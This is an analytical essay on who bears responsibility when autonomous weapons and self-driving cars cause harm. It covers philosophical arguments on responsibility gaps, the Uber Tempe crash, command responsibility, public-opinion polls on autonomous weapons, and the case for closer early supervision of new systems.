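If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, a court would look for whoever programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station. Responsibility is harder to assign when a drone sent to find army trucks hits a bread van instead, because nobody aimed at the van and the only supervisor may have been looking at another screen.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the name "responsibility gap" to cases where an autonomous system causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Some writers think such gaps are reason enough to ban autonomous weapons. Others worry that the public and the courts will respond to such cases by blaming whoever was nearest the controls.

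### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, built the best-known argument for a ban on an imaginary case. An aircraft run by advanced AI bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine understood the situation and had reasons for what it did, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes trial, but Sparrow, a philosopher, argues that nobody could fairly stand trial for the machine:

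1. An army may fight only in ways that leave someone responsible for the deaths it causes, especially those of civilians. Otherwise it treats its victims like vermin, and their relatives cannot learn who killed them or why.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns will make choices they could not predict. Sparrow compares them to the parents of grown-up children.
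3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence the machine's choice of target without determining it.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility makes sense only for something that people could punish, and punishment requires the ability to suffer.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible, so using the weapon is wrong.

The first step is close to the dignity argument. The second and third steps assume a machine far more independent than the drones now flying over Ukraine. Sparrow accepts this and says that existing weapons are like artillery, in that the officer who orders the attack remains responsible. He worries about later machines, which he compares to child soldiers. Child soldiers make choices that no commander fully controls, but they are too young to be blamed for them.

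Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers also helps his critics. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. The conviction didn't depend on what any particular child did in combat. A court could similarly punish a commander for releasing an unpredictable weapon over a town. Sparrow could answer that a victim's family would still have nobody to blame for the death itself, but they could blame the commander for the danger that led to it.

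*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the journal that published Sparrow's article, rejects his picture of a machine that truly decides but bears no responsibility for its decisions. It argues that either the machine is a responsible agent or its "decisions" are really those of the people who built and used it. Child soldiers suggest that it is possible to decide without being responsible, but software that matches a van to a learned pattern does not decide in the way a child does, so the reply seems right about present weapons.

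Sparrow thought that human approval would avoid the problem only for a while, because faster combat and vulnerable radio links would push armies to drop it. He also saw that approval might not be enough. If a pilot fires because a computer has wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame.

### Known risks, state liability and ordinary accidents

The most common reply is that commanders are responsible for the known risks they accept. Suppose tests show that a drone hits a civilian vehicle by mistake in one attack out of 1,000, and a commander orders 200 attacks. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. She can answer for taking that risk over a town even though she cannot know which attack will go wrong. If nobody tested the drone, she can answer for launching it untested. A gap in responsibility remains only when competent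 testers missed a fault that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, as can also happen with brakes and aircraft engines.

Sparrow finds it odd to treat a "smart" weapon like a stray shell, when armies buy such weapons because they are supposed to choose targets well. But a weapon can be more accurate than a shell and still fail at a rate its user knows.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, would close any remaining responsibility gap with a "blank check", in which a person of high standing agrees beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the machines do. Punishing a volunteer is less unfair than punishing an officer who never agreed. Still, a general close to retirement might sign without much thought. The arrangement would protect civilians better if the signer could also forbid the launch, because they would then have a strong motive to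 read the test results.

States can also pay for harm without anyone identifying a guilty individual. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and liable to compensate for violations. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, though it did not admit liability. The Protocol's rule leaves a large gap, because an honest mistake after reasonable precautions may not violate the law. The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has therefore proposed that states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when nobody was at fault. That would help families, but a rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense.

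Defenders of autonomous weapons can add that ordinary war already has such gaps. The Navy did not punish the captain who shot down Flight 655, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody for the Kabul strike, although people made the decisions in both cases. Sparrow concedes that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons, including anti-personnel mines, that typically leave nobody responsible. Investigators can also still question people who go unpunished. They could ask the Kabul crew why they thought the car was carrying a bomb. After an autonomous attack, investigators may have only a log that nobody can interpret.

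These replies defeat Sparrow's argument as a case against every autonomous weapon now in use. But they work only if the same person knew the weapon's failure rate, or had a duty to find out, and had the power to stop its use. An army can easily divide that knowledge and power among people who never speak to one another.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions meant to prevent this. They adapted both from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions.

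**Tracking** requires a system, including its operators as well as its software, to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. To test this, one imagines the scene slightly changed and asks whether the system would register children beside the target and hold its fire, and whether it would also register their absence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. Its correct answers depended on the background rather than the animals, so it would have identified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

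**Tracing** requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justly blame them for those effects. That person need not be present when the effects occur. A drunk driver may be unable to brake properly, but we blame him for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive.

Neither condition requires a human in the loop, and having one does not guarantee that the system meets them. Meaningful control also does not make an attack lawful. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon because it suits her plan, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that she is guilty because she has meaningful control.

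### One supervisor and six drones

Suppose six drones are hunting army trucks over a town. Their software cannot reliably detect children, so one supervisor has to spot them. She has 8 seconds to veto each attack, and each drone raises an alert about once a minute.

With one drone, she can spend the whole 8 seconds looking at the street. With several, the veto windows start to overlap. If the alerts arrive at random:

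share of alerts that overlap with another = 1 − e^(−2 × veto window × alerts per second from the other drones)

For two drones the share is about 23%, and for six it is about 74%. A child's life may then depend on whether another drone has just raised an alert two streets away. Like the snow in the wolf example, that other alert is irrelevant, so the arrangement fails the tracking condition. It would do much better if the drones waited for approval, because an alert the supervisor overlooked would then not lead to an attack.

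Tracing depends on what the people involved know. They might divide the knowledge like this:

| Person | Knows the software misses children? | Accepts responsibility for the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | No, because the army is supposed to supervise the drones |
| Commander | No, because he trusts the sales brochure | Yes |
| Supervisor | No, because nobody showed her the tests | Yes |

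One person knows about the fault and a different person accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a similar example and call it a responsibility gap.

The obvious remedy is to show the commander the test results before he assigns six drones to one person. They doubt the scholar Roorda's argument that commanders already keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures, because a commander would also have to judge the software's reliability, its resistance to hacking and the operators' training. Their own condition has a weakness here too, because a commander who has been given a 300-page test report is in a position to understand the weapon whether or not he reads the report.

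They also expect operators to check beforehand whether a system will let them do their duty, and expect designers to make that check possible. The supervisor can do little once two windows overlap, but she could say before take-off that six drones are too many. If her superiors ignored her, much of the blame should pass to them.

### The moral crumple zone

Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to act as an "accountability attractor", so that courts can find someone responsible when the use of a weapon breaks the law. But it could also attract blame to the wrong person. Elish (2019) named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

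One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, but no instrument in the control room showed the water level directly. The operators misread the signs and shut off the emergency pumps. Early newspaper reports blamed human error, though managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began.

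Elish found a similar pattern after Air France Flight 447 fell into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot had switched off. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on that aircraft.

The operators in both cases did make serious mistakes, so they were not merely scapegoats, but Elish objects that attention stopped with them. Operators are not always blamed. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the cause before the public heard of it. A handful of chosen cases cannot show how common moral crumple zones are. They do suggest that a supervisor is most exposed to blame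 when an accident makes headlines at once and she could, in principle, have stopped it, which is the position of a drone supervisor with a veto.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so she was a human on the loop. The table covers the last six seconds before impact, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

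| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded its record of her movement at each switch |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency but held back from acting for one second |
| 1 | Vasquez looked up |
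| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the wheel |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour |

Vasquez had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow the car. But the car's alert came a fifth of a second before impact, so supervision could work only if Vasquez noticed the danger before then.

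Uber had made close human supervision necessary. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it would not brake hard to soften a crash it could no longer avoid. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the car drove itself, because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

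Uber also supervised its test drivers poorly. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that the test unit had no formal safety plan. A camera was filming Vasquez, but the NTSB found that managers rarely checked such recordings. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight.

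The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and nobody prosecuted its managers. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

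Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had control and neglected it, so holding her responsible was not unfair in itself. But the managers who removed the second driver and left the recordings unwatched had more power to prevent the death in Tempe than she did, and they had months to act. Only Vasquez was prosecuted, though punishing her did not require sparing the others responsible.

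### Command responsibility

Military law has a doctrine for reaching past the person at the controls. Under command responsibility, a superior can be guilty because of what subordinates did, even without ordering it. The rules vary between courts, but they generally require three things:

- The superior had effective control over the people who committed the crime.
- The superior knew about the crime or had reason to know. The International Criminal Court's test for military commanders is whether they "should have known".
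- The superior failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the crime or to punish those who committed it.

The doctrine of command responsibility fits autonomous weapons badly, because a drone has no intentions and cannot be tried as a subordinate who committed a crime. The drone's supervisor is a subordinate, but missing a child on one of six screens is carelessness, and most war crimes require intent or something close to it. Without an underlying crime, the commander is not liable under the doctrine. It works best when a supervisor deliberately lets drones attack civilians and the commander ignores it.

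Prosecutors could instead charge the commander for the launch itself. The case is straightforward if he knew the drone would hit civilians and wanted it to, but much harder if he only took a foolish risk, since the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. Russia, Israel and the United States do not belong to that court.

Responsibility is harder to assign in coalitions. An article in The Cove describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target proposed by a partner country's software. Analysts she has never met spent 16 hours preparing it, and her lawyer has 30 seconds to advise her. The analysts and the software's engineers are not her subordinates, but she is likely to be blamed for their mistakes because her name is on the approval.

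JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* reports that the chair of the Geneva expert group asked states in April 2026 to operate autonomous weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control". That would establish who is in charge, but it would not make carelessness a war crime. The Cove makes the more practical suggestion that, after each strike based on an AI recommendation, the unit record which model was used, the model's confidence level, and what people did to verify the recommendation. Such records would make it hard for a commander to claim that he had no reason to know about repeated mistakes.

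Ordinary military discipline may be more useful than war crimes law because it can punish neglect. American service members, for example, can be court-martialed for neglecting a duty they should have known about. If standing orders allowed each supervisor only one drone over a town, a commander who assigned six to one supervisor would have broken those orders before any drone took off, and a prosecutor would not need to prove what the commander expected the drones to do.

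## What the public thinks and how far it should count

If an army limits each supervisor to one drone over a town, it needs more staff or must make fewer attacks, so commanders might not order this unless politicians insist. Politicians listen to voters. Campaigners for a treaty cite opinion polls as proof that people reject autonomous weapons, while governments assure voters that humans remain in charge. Most people want a human to make the decision to kill, but their answers change a good deal with the question, and pollsters have seldom asked the people who live where the drones fly.

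### Polls in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analyses their answers, given on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The least popular use in every country was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield "without human intervention", but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. About 95% of the variation in support was among people within the same country, not between countries.

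An American poll asked more directly about human approval. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Only 21% wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% preferred to research but not deploy them.

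About ten days later the same company surveyed 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours limits on AI. In the resulting *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 73% supported requiring a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system could take a life, and 13% opposed it. Yet 29% agreed that AI weapons should sometimes decide by themselves. That figure is hard to interpret because the pollsters asked a yes-or-no question but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

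Both polls took place during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on the company's models, which may have affected the answers. But 56% of the people in ITIF's poll had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so many were probably giving a first reaction.

Older international surveys found clearer opposition. In December 2020 Ipsos asked people in 28 countries about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch reported in *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) that 62% opposed their use, 21% supported it and 17% were unsure. The campaign against such weapons had commissioned the survey. In a similar 2018 poll, described in *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries*, Ipsos explained that the weapons would choose and attack targets by themselves, unlike the drones then in use, and asked people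 how they felt about using them in war. Half of Indian respondents supported their use, and Israelis split evenly, with 41% in favor and 41% opposed.

The 2018 question was about war in general, while the 2026 question described a defensive system, and the lists of countries differ. The surveys therefore don't show that people have grown used to the idea since 2018.

### How the question changes the answer

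In one of the earliest surveys on the subject, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. In *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013), she reported that active-duty troops were the most strongly opposed, which is evidence against the idea that opposition comes only from people who know little about war.

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how firm such opposition was by varying what people read before they answered. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, support was 41% when the weapons were for attack and worked no better than the alternatives, and 61% when they protected American soldiers and worked better. Carpenter objected that these scenarios favoured the weapons, in *How not to measure the public conscience*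 (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Horowitz denied this in his reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). He also argued that someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, and that a simple poll cannot separate the two attitudes, a problem that applies to most of these polls.

Fear of rivals has a similar effect. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% if other countries were developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Jungherr and colleagues also found that people in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland who distrusted Russia were somewhat more favourable to military AI. To the researchers' surprise, so were people who thought AI in general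 was risky. The researchers suggest that some people may think their own army needs a technology if it is dangerous.

None of these questions mentioned civilians near the target. The best experiment that did is *Algorithmic Aversion?* by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024). In June 2022 they gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-backed force fighting the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force suspected there was a training camp in a village, and its commander could send either a remotely piloted drone or one that chose its own target. Either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents. Some participants also read figures, supposedly from earlier operations, on how often each type made that mistake.

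The researchers report the differences between groups as odds ratios. Applied to the 7% in the group without figures, these ratios give roughly the following percentages.

| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No figures | 7% |
| Both drones equally risky | about 13% |
| Piloted drone somewhat riskier | about 61% |
| Piloted drone much riskier | about 66% |

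A separate group of 300 people, given no figures, guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target 55% of the time and the piloted one 37%. Many people therefore seem to want a pilot because they expect a pilot to kill fewer civilians, which helps to explain the low starting point. But accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, since almost nine in ten chose the pilot when the risks were equal. About a third kept to that choice even when the pilot was much more dangerous to the villagers. Some of them may have ignored or disbelieved the figures, while others were presumably willing to accept more civilian deaths to keep a person in charge.

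*Beyond Killer Robots* did not test accuracy. Another experiment by Rosendorf's group suggests that Americans are not unusual. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the researchers repeated the question about risk in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and people reacted similarly in all four countries. Their reactions did not differ significantly between scenarios where the enemy was a terrorist group and those where it was an aggressive state.

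*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also describes a 2024 Japanese study that is harder to reconcile with the low starting point. Participants cared more about sparing civilians than about sparing soldiers, but showed no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over autonomous ones.

### Blame, dignity and familiarity

Philosophers' main objections to autonomous weapons had less effect on people's choices than accuracy did. Rosendorf and his colleagues told one group that both drones were equally risky and that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. This did not make the autonomous drone significantly more popular. In another survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose it.

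The results on dignity are mixed. People who scored high on a measure of concern for dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, though many chose it anyway once it was safer for civilians. In the larger survey, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two ways of being killed, although 41% called death by computer program less ethical. Most people may not use the word "dignity" to express the objection. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, 66% of opponents agreed that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line", while 42% worried about malfunctions.

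Ilse Verdiesen, then studying at Delft for the Dutch army, gave 239 employees of the Dutch defence ministry one of three stories in *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (2017). The weapon was a drone with a human operator, an autonomous weapon, or an autonomous weapon that could plan and set its own goals, but its actions and their result were the same in every story. Respondents trusted the human-operated drone more than the autonomous weapons, supported it more, and thought it showed more respect for human dignity.

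In a later study, civilians rated the autonomous weapon and the human-operated drone equally on trust and dignity, but they were more anxious about the autonomous weapon and less willing to support it. They also blamed it more than the drone for the same harm, while military respondents blamed the drone more. That should worry any supervisor whose conduct other officers will judge after an accident. The samples were small, and Verdiesen's groups were uneven in size, perhaps because people who expected a survey on autonomous weapons dropped out when they read about an ordinary drone.

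Experience of a technology often makes people more comfortable with it, and companies can build trust by releasing a product in stages, but weapons may be an exception. *Adopting AI* (2023) compared American opinion in 2018 and 2020 on self-driving vehicles, automated surgery, cyber defence and autonomous weapons. People who knew more about AI were more favourable to all of these except the weapons. Few people have direct experience of autonomous weapons, but many have seen films about them. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported in 2018 that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to real ones. The films may have influenced them, or people who already feared such machines may have enjoyed the films more.

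### Police robots in San Francisco

San Francisco's 2022 argument over police robots shows how strongly people can object to an armed machine even when a human fully controls it. California had begun requiring police forces to get local approval for military-style equipment, so the city's police had to write down what they would use their robots for. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's elected Board of Supervisors, proposed a sentence that forbade using robots as force against any person. The police replaced it with one that allowed officers to kill with robots when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was better.

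The robots ran on wheels or tracks and were mostly for handling bombs and inspecting dangerous places. The police said they did not intend to fit them with guns but might send one in with an explosive charge, for instance during a mass shooting. Dallas police had killed a gunman that way in 2016, after he shot dead five officers. On 29 November the council approved the policy by eight votes to three, amended so that only a few senior officers could authorise such an attack, and only after considering alternatives.

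The vote made headlines around the world. Dozens of local groups objected, and protesters gathered outside City Hall. The policy needed a second vote, normally a formality, but on 6 December the council prohibited deadly use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. One member who had voted in favour said publicly that he regretted his vote.

Under the proposal, an officer would have driven the robot by remote control, decided whom to kill and set off the charge, so the weapon would not have been autonomous. That is about as much human control as Noel Sharkey's strictest level requires. Some people may have thought the robots were autonomous, because many headlines used the phrase "killer robots". But the opponents on the council knew how the robots worked. They objected that the policy would militarise the police, make killing easier, and put Black and Latino residents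 at particular risk. An explosion in a block of flats could also injure the neighbours, even with an officer in control.

The San Francisco case is an example of Horowitz's problem of mixed attitudes outside a survey. A pollster who had asked residents about "killer robots" that week might have recorded strong opposition and attributed it to autonomy. Better supervision would not have satisfied the objectors, because they did not want the police to have this kind of force at all. The council's reversal also does not show what most residents thought, because the council was responding to protesters, organised groups and bad publicity, which together may or may not have represented the city.

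### The dictates of public conscience

Campaigners argue that public opinion matters legally as well as politically. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, broke the deadlock with a paragraph about cases the treaty did not cover. Additional Protocol I contains a modern version, known as the Martens clause. Under it, where no treaty applies, civilians and combatants are still protected by principles derived from established custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience".

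The argument from the Martens clause is that using autonomous weapons would violate the public conscience, because no treaty deals specifically with them and most people oppose them. Millar and Moon (2015) argued in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* that the clause allows the public a say on new weapons, but they thought many polls were too badly designed for this purpose.

Lawyers disagree about how much legal force the Martens Clause has by itself. On a narrow reading, it only restates that customary law still binds states when no treaty rule covers a case. On a broad reading, the principles of humanity and public conscience can make a weapon unlawful even if no other rule prohibits it. The United States could also reply that existing rules already cover autonomous weapons, because distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to them.

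Before the International Court of Justice advised on the legality of nuclear weapons in 1996, campaigners sent it millions of signed "declarations of public conscience". The judges described the Martens clause as an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but they could not conclude that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance, including when a state's survival was at stake. A survey on drones seems unlikely to carry more weight than those signatures did.

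"Conscience" also suggests a conviction people hold after some thought. A quick answer to a question someone has just encountered is weak evidence of that, whichever side it favours. Polls that first give people arguments, evidence and time to discuss them would be better. So would the public positions of governments, churches and professional bodies, such as October's vote by 163 states for negotiations on autonomous weapons, though governments do not always share their citizens' views.

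### Whose opinion should count

Even without the Martens clause, there are good reasons to listen to the public. A democracy kills in its citizens' name and with their taxes, so they have a claim to decide what methods it uses. Rules that most voters reject are also unlikely to last. And people should normally have a say over risks that others impose on them, which makes the opinion of those in danger especially important.

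In San Francisco these reasons supported one another, because the residents whom the robots might have killed or saved also elected the council. For most drone strikes, the voters and the people at risk live in different countries. An American who supports human approval of strikes is giving an opinion about how other people may die. That opinion matters for American legitimacy, but it cannot replace the consent of a family in Minab or Zaporizhzhia.

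Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that their nine countries include no active war zone. The 2018 Ipsos poll covered Israel, where people have lived under rocket fire, but not Gaza. In 2015 the Open Roboethics Institute asked people to imagine being the target. It found that 71% would rather their country used remotely operated weapons than autonomous ones, and 60% would rather be attacked by remotely operated ones. But guesses from people living in safety are a poor substitute for the views of people who have been bombed. Pollsters have kept working in Ukraine throughout the war, so they could ask residents of its cities. Those residents might well want autonomous guns to shoot down incoming drones, but also want the drones banned.

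The other common objection to relying on public opinion is that it is unstable, but the experiments show two different kinds of change. When Rosendorf's participants learned that the autonomous drone was safer for the villagers, most of them chose it. Someone who always prefers the weapon that kills fewer civilians will give different answers as the facts change, while holding the same principle. The shift in Gallup's survey is different. A rival's weapons programme may be a reason to build one's own, but it does not make either country's weapons better at recognising a child. Opposition that disappears for that reason offers civilians little protection when governments are most eager to use the weapons.

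Public opinion should count for more on some questions than on others. Voters are entitled to decide that they would rather lose some military advantage than let a machine choose whom to kill, or that their police should have no armed robots. Experiments should settle factual questions, such as whether a supervisor with 8 seconds will notice a child. Voters' wishes should also count for more when they ask their own army to be more careful than the law requires than when they would allow it to be less careful, because carelessness harms foreigners, who have no vote. This principle has limits, because requiring human approval can kill people in a city under rocket attack, and those people have the better claim to decide whether to require it.

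### Reassurance without protection

Public demand for human control can lead governments to provide only the appearance of it. The American pollsters asked whether a human should approve lethal force or make the final decision, but not how long that person should have, what they should know, or how many other targets they should be considering. A government could therefore meet the demand of the 79% in ITIF's poll by having an officer approve a target every 20 seconds.

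Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in May 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions", according to Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026). On the available evidence, humans did make the decisions in the Minab school strike, but that did not protect the children. Few voters were in a position to notice the problem. Mother Jones also describes a survey by YouGov and the Institute for Global Affairs in which only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the Iran war.

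The polls may even draw attention away from the kind of software used before that strike. Of the three lethal uses that Jungherr and colleagues described, people were most comfortable with AI that identifies possible targets for air strikes. The person between the software and the strike protects civilians only by noticing mistakes, though having a person there makes this use sound safer than a machine that fires by itself.

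When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans about reading medical scans, 81% wanted both AI and a human, even if AI alone had proved more accurate than the human. This preference is reasonable if the doctor looks at the scan and can see things the software misses, but much less so if the doctor only signs the result. The question did not distinguish between these cases, and a hospital patient would also find it hard to tell them apart.

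Politicians have an incentive to choose the form of supervision that is easiest to announce. If a second officer spent 20 seconds on each of 1,000 buildings, the review would add less than six hours of work, and the minister could say that two people had approved every strike. Checking a recent satellite image of each building would protect civilians better, but it would take longer and sound less impressive to the public.

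Voters could judge promises of human supervision better if they knew how often supervisors caught mistakes. An army could plant fake errors in the work its supervisors check and publish the share they found. If it refused to publish the figure because it might help an enemy, it could still give it to a parliamentary committee. If supervisors missed most of the planted errors, the committee could ask why they were assigned to watch drones over a town.

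## Whether new technology should start under closer supervision

An army that has just bought a weapon cannot yet publish figures on how often people catch its mistakes. Many engineers and regulators would therefore supervise any new system closely at first and relax supervision as it builds a record. Robotaxi companies have done roughly this on public streets and have had to report their crashes, so they supply much better evidence than armies do.

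### What a strict start buys and costs

Testers can only look for failures they have thought of. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, was expanding to 15 cities in August while its cars kept encountering situations they had no script to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A supervisor who can stop the machine may limit the harm from a failure that nobody anticipated.

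The supervisors are also new to the technology, and a crew that has never seen its software make a mistake doesn't know what one looks like on the screen. If the crew must approve every action for the first few months, it sees many good proposals and a few bad ones while it can still refuse them. Engineers can also study the refusals to see where the crew's judgment differed from the program's output.

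Supporters of new technology have a selfish reason to want close supervision at first, since one early disaster can end a useful project. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, less than three years after the Tempe crash.

Delaying the release of a safer technology can also lead to deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND compared releasing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios, and in some it saved more than half a million over several decades. That result depends on the cars continuing to improve and the public still accepting them after crashes.

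The risk of starting a new weapon under strict supervision depends on its task. Waiting for human approval is far more dangerous when a system is defending a city against rockets than when a drone is attacking army trucks on a road, so the case for requiring approval at first is much stronger for the drone, even if both systems are equally new.

Temporary supervision can also outlast its usefulness. In 1865 the British Parliament required somebody to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any steam engine on the road, carrying a red flag. Parliament shortened the distance and dropped the flag in 1878, but somebody still had to walk in front until 1896. By then the rule was holding back light motor cars, which did not exist in 1865.

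An army that fears its enemy will automate first has little patience for a trial period, and may end supervision before it has the evidence to justify doing so. If the Ukrainian account is right, Russia was still testing its autonomous drones when it sent them to petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia.

A rule could guard against both ending closer supervision too early and keeping it too long by stating in advance what evidence would justify less supervision and who will judge that evidence. An expiry date alone would end supervision whether or not the machine was safe.

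### From the safety driver to the empty seat

Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009 with a safety driver at the wheel. The project became Waymo, which ran some cars in the Phoenix suburbs with nobody in the driver's seat in 2017 and opened driverless rides there to the general public in October 2020. California created separate permits for the same stages of testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying the public.

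American policy has treated weapons and cars differently, as Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) point out in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on weapons called for human judgment, while the transport department's 2018 guidance no longer assumed that a car needs a human driver, though some states still required safety drivers. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as being able to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on trust in how the machine performs. Robotaxi companies have moved from direct towards indirect control, so the safety of pedestrians now depends on whether that trust is justified.

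The best published evidence is favourable to driverless cars. In a 2025 paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo examined 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without a safety driver. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Serious crashes are rare, so the second figure is uncertain, and the true reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from 39% to 99%. Waymo later reported on its website a 91% reduction in serious crashes over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

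Waymo produced all these figures and has an interest in how they look. But federal rules require companies to report crashes, so outsiders can check its crash counts more easily than its mileage. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have produced. Neither study is fully independent, though a company would find it hard to hide enough injuries to reverse such large differences.

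Cars that are safe on average can still be dangerous in particular situations. Federal agencies opened investigations after Waymo cars drove past school buses while children were getting on or off, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child outside an elementary school in California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and used its own model to estimate that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. Even if that estimate is right, the cars may need closer supervision around school buses than elsewhere.

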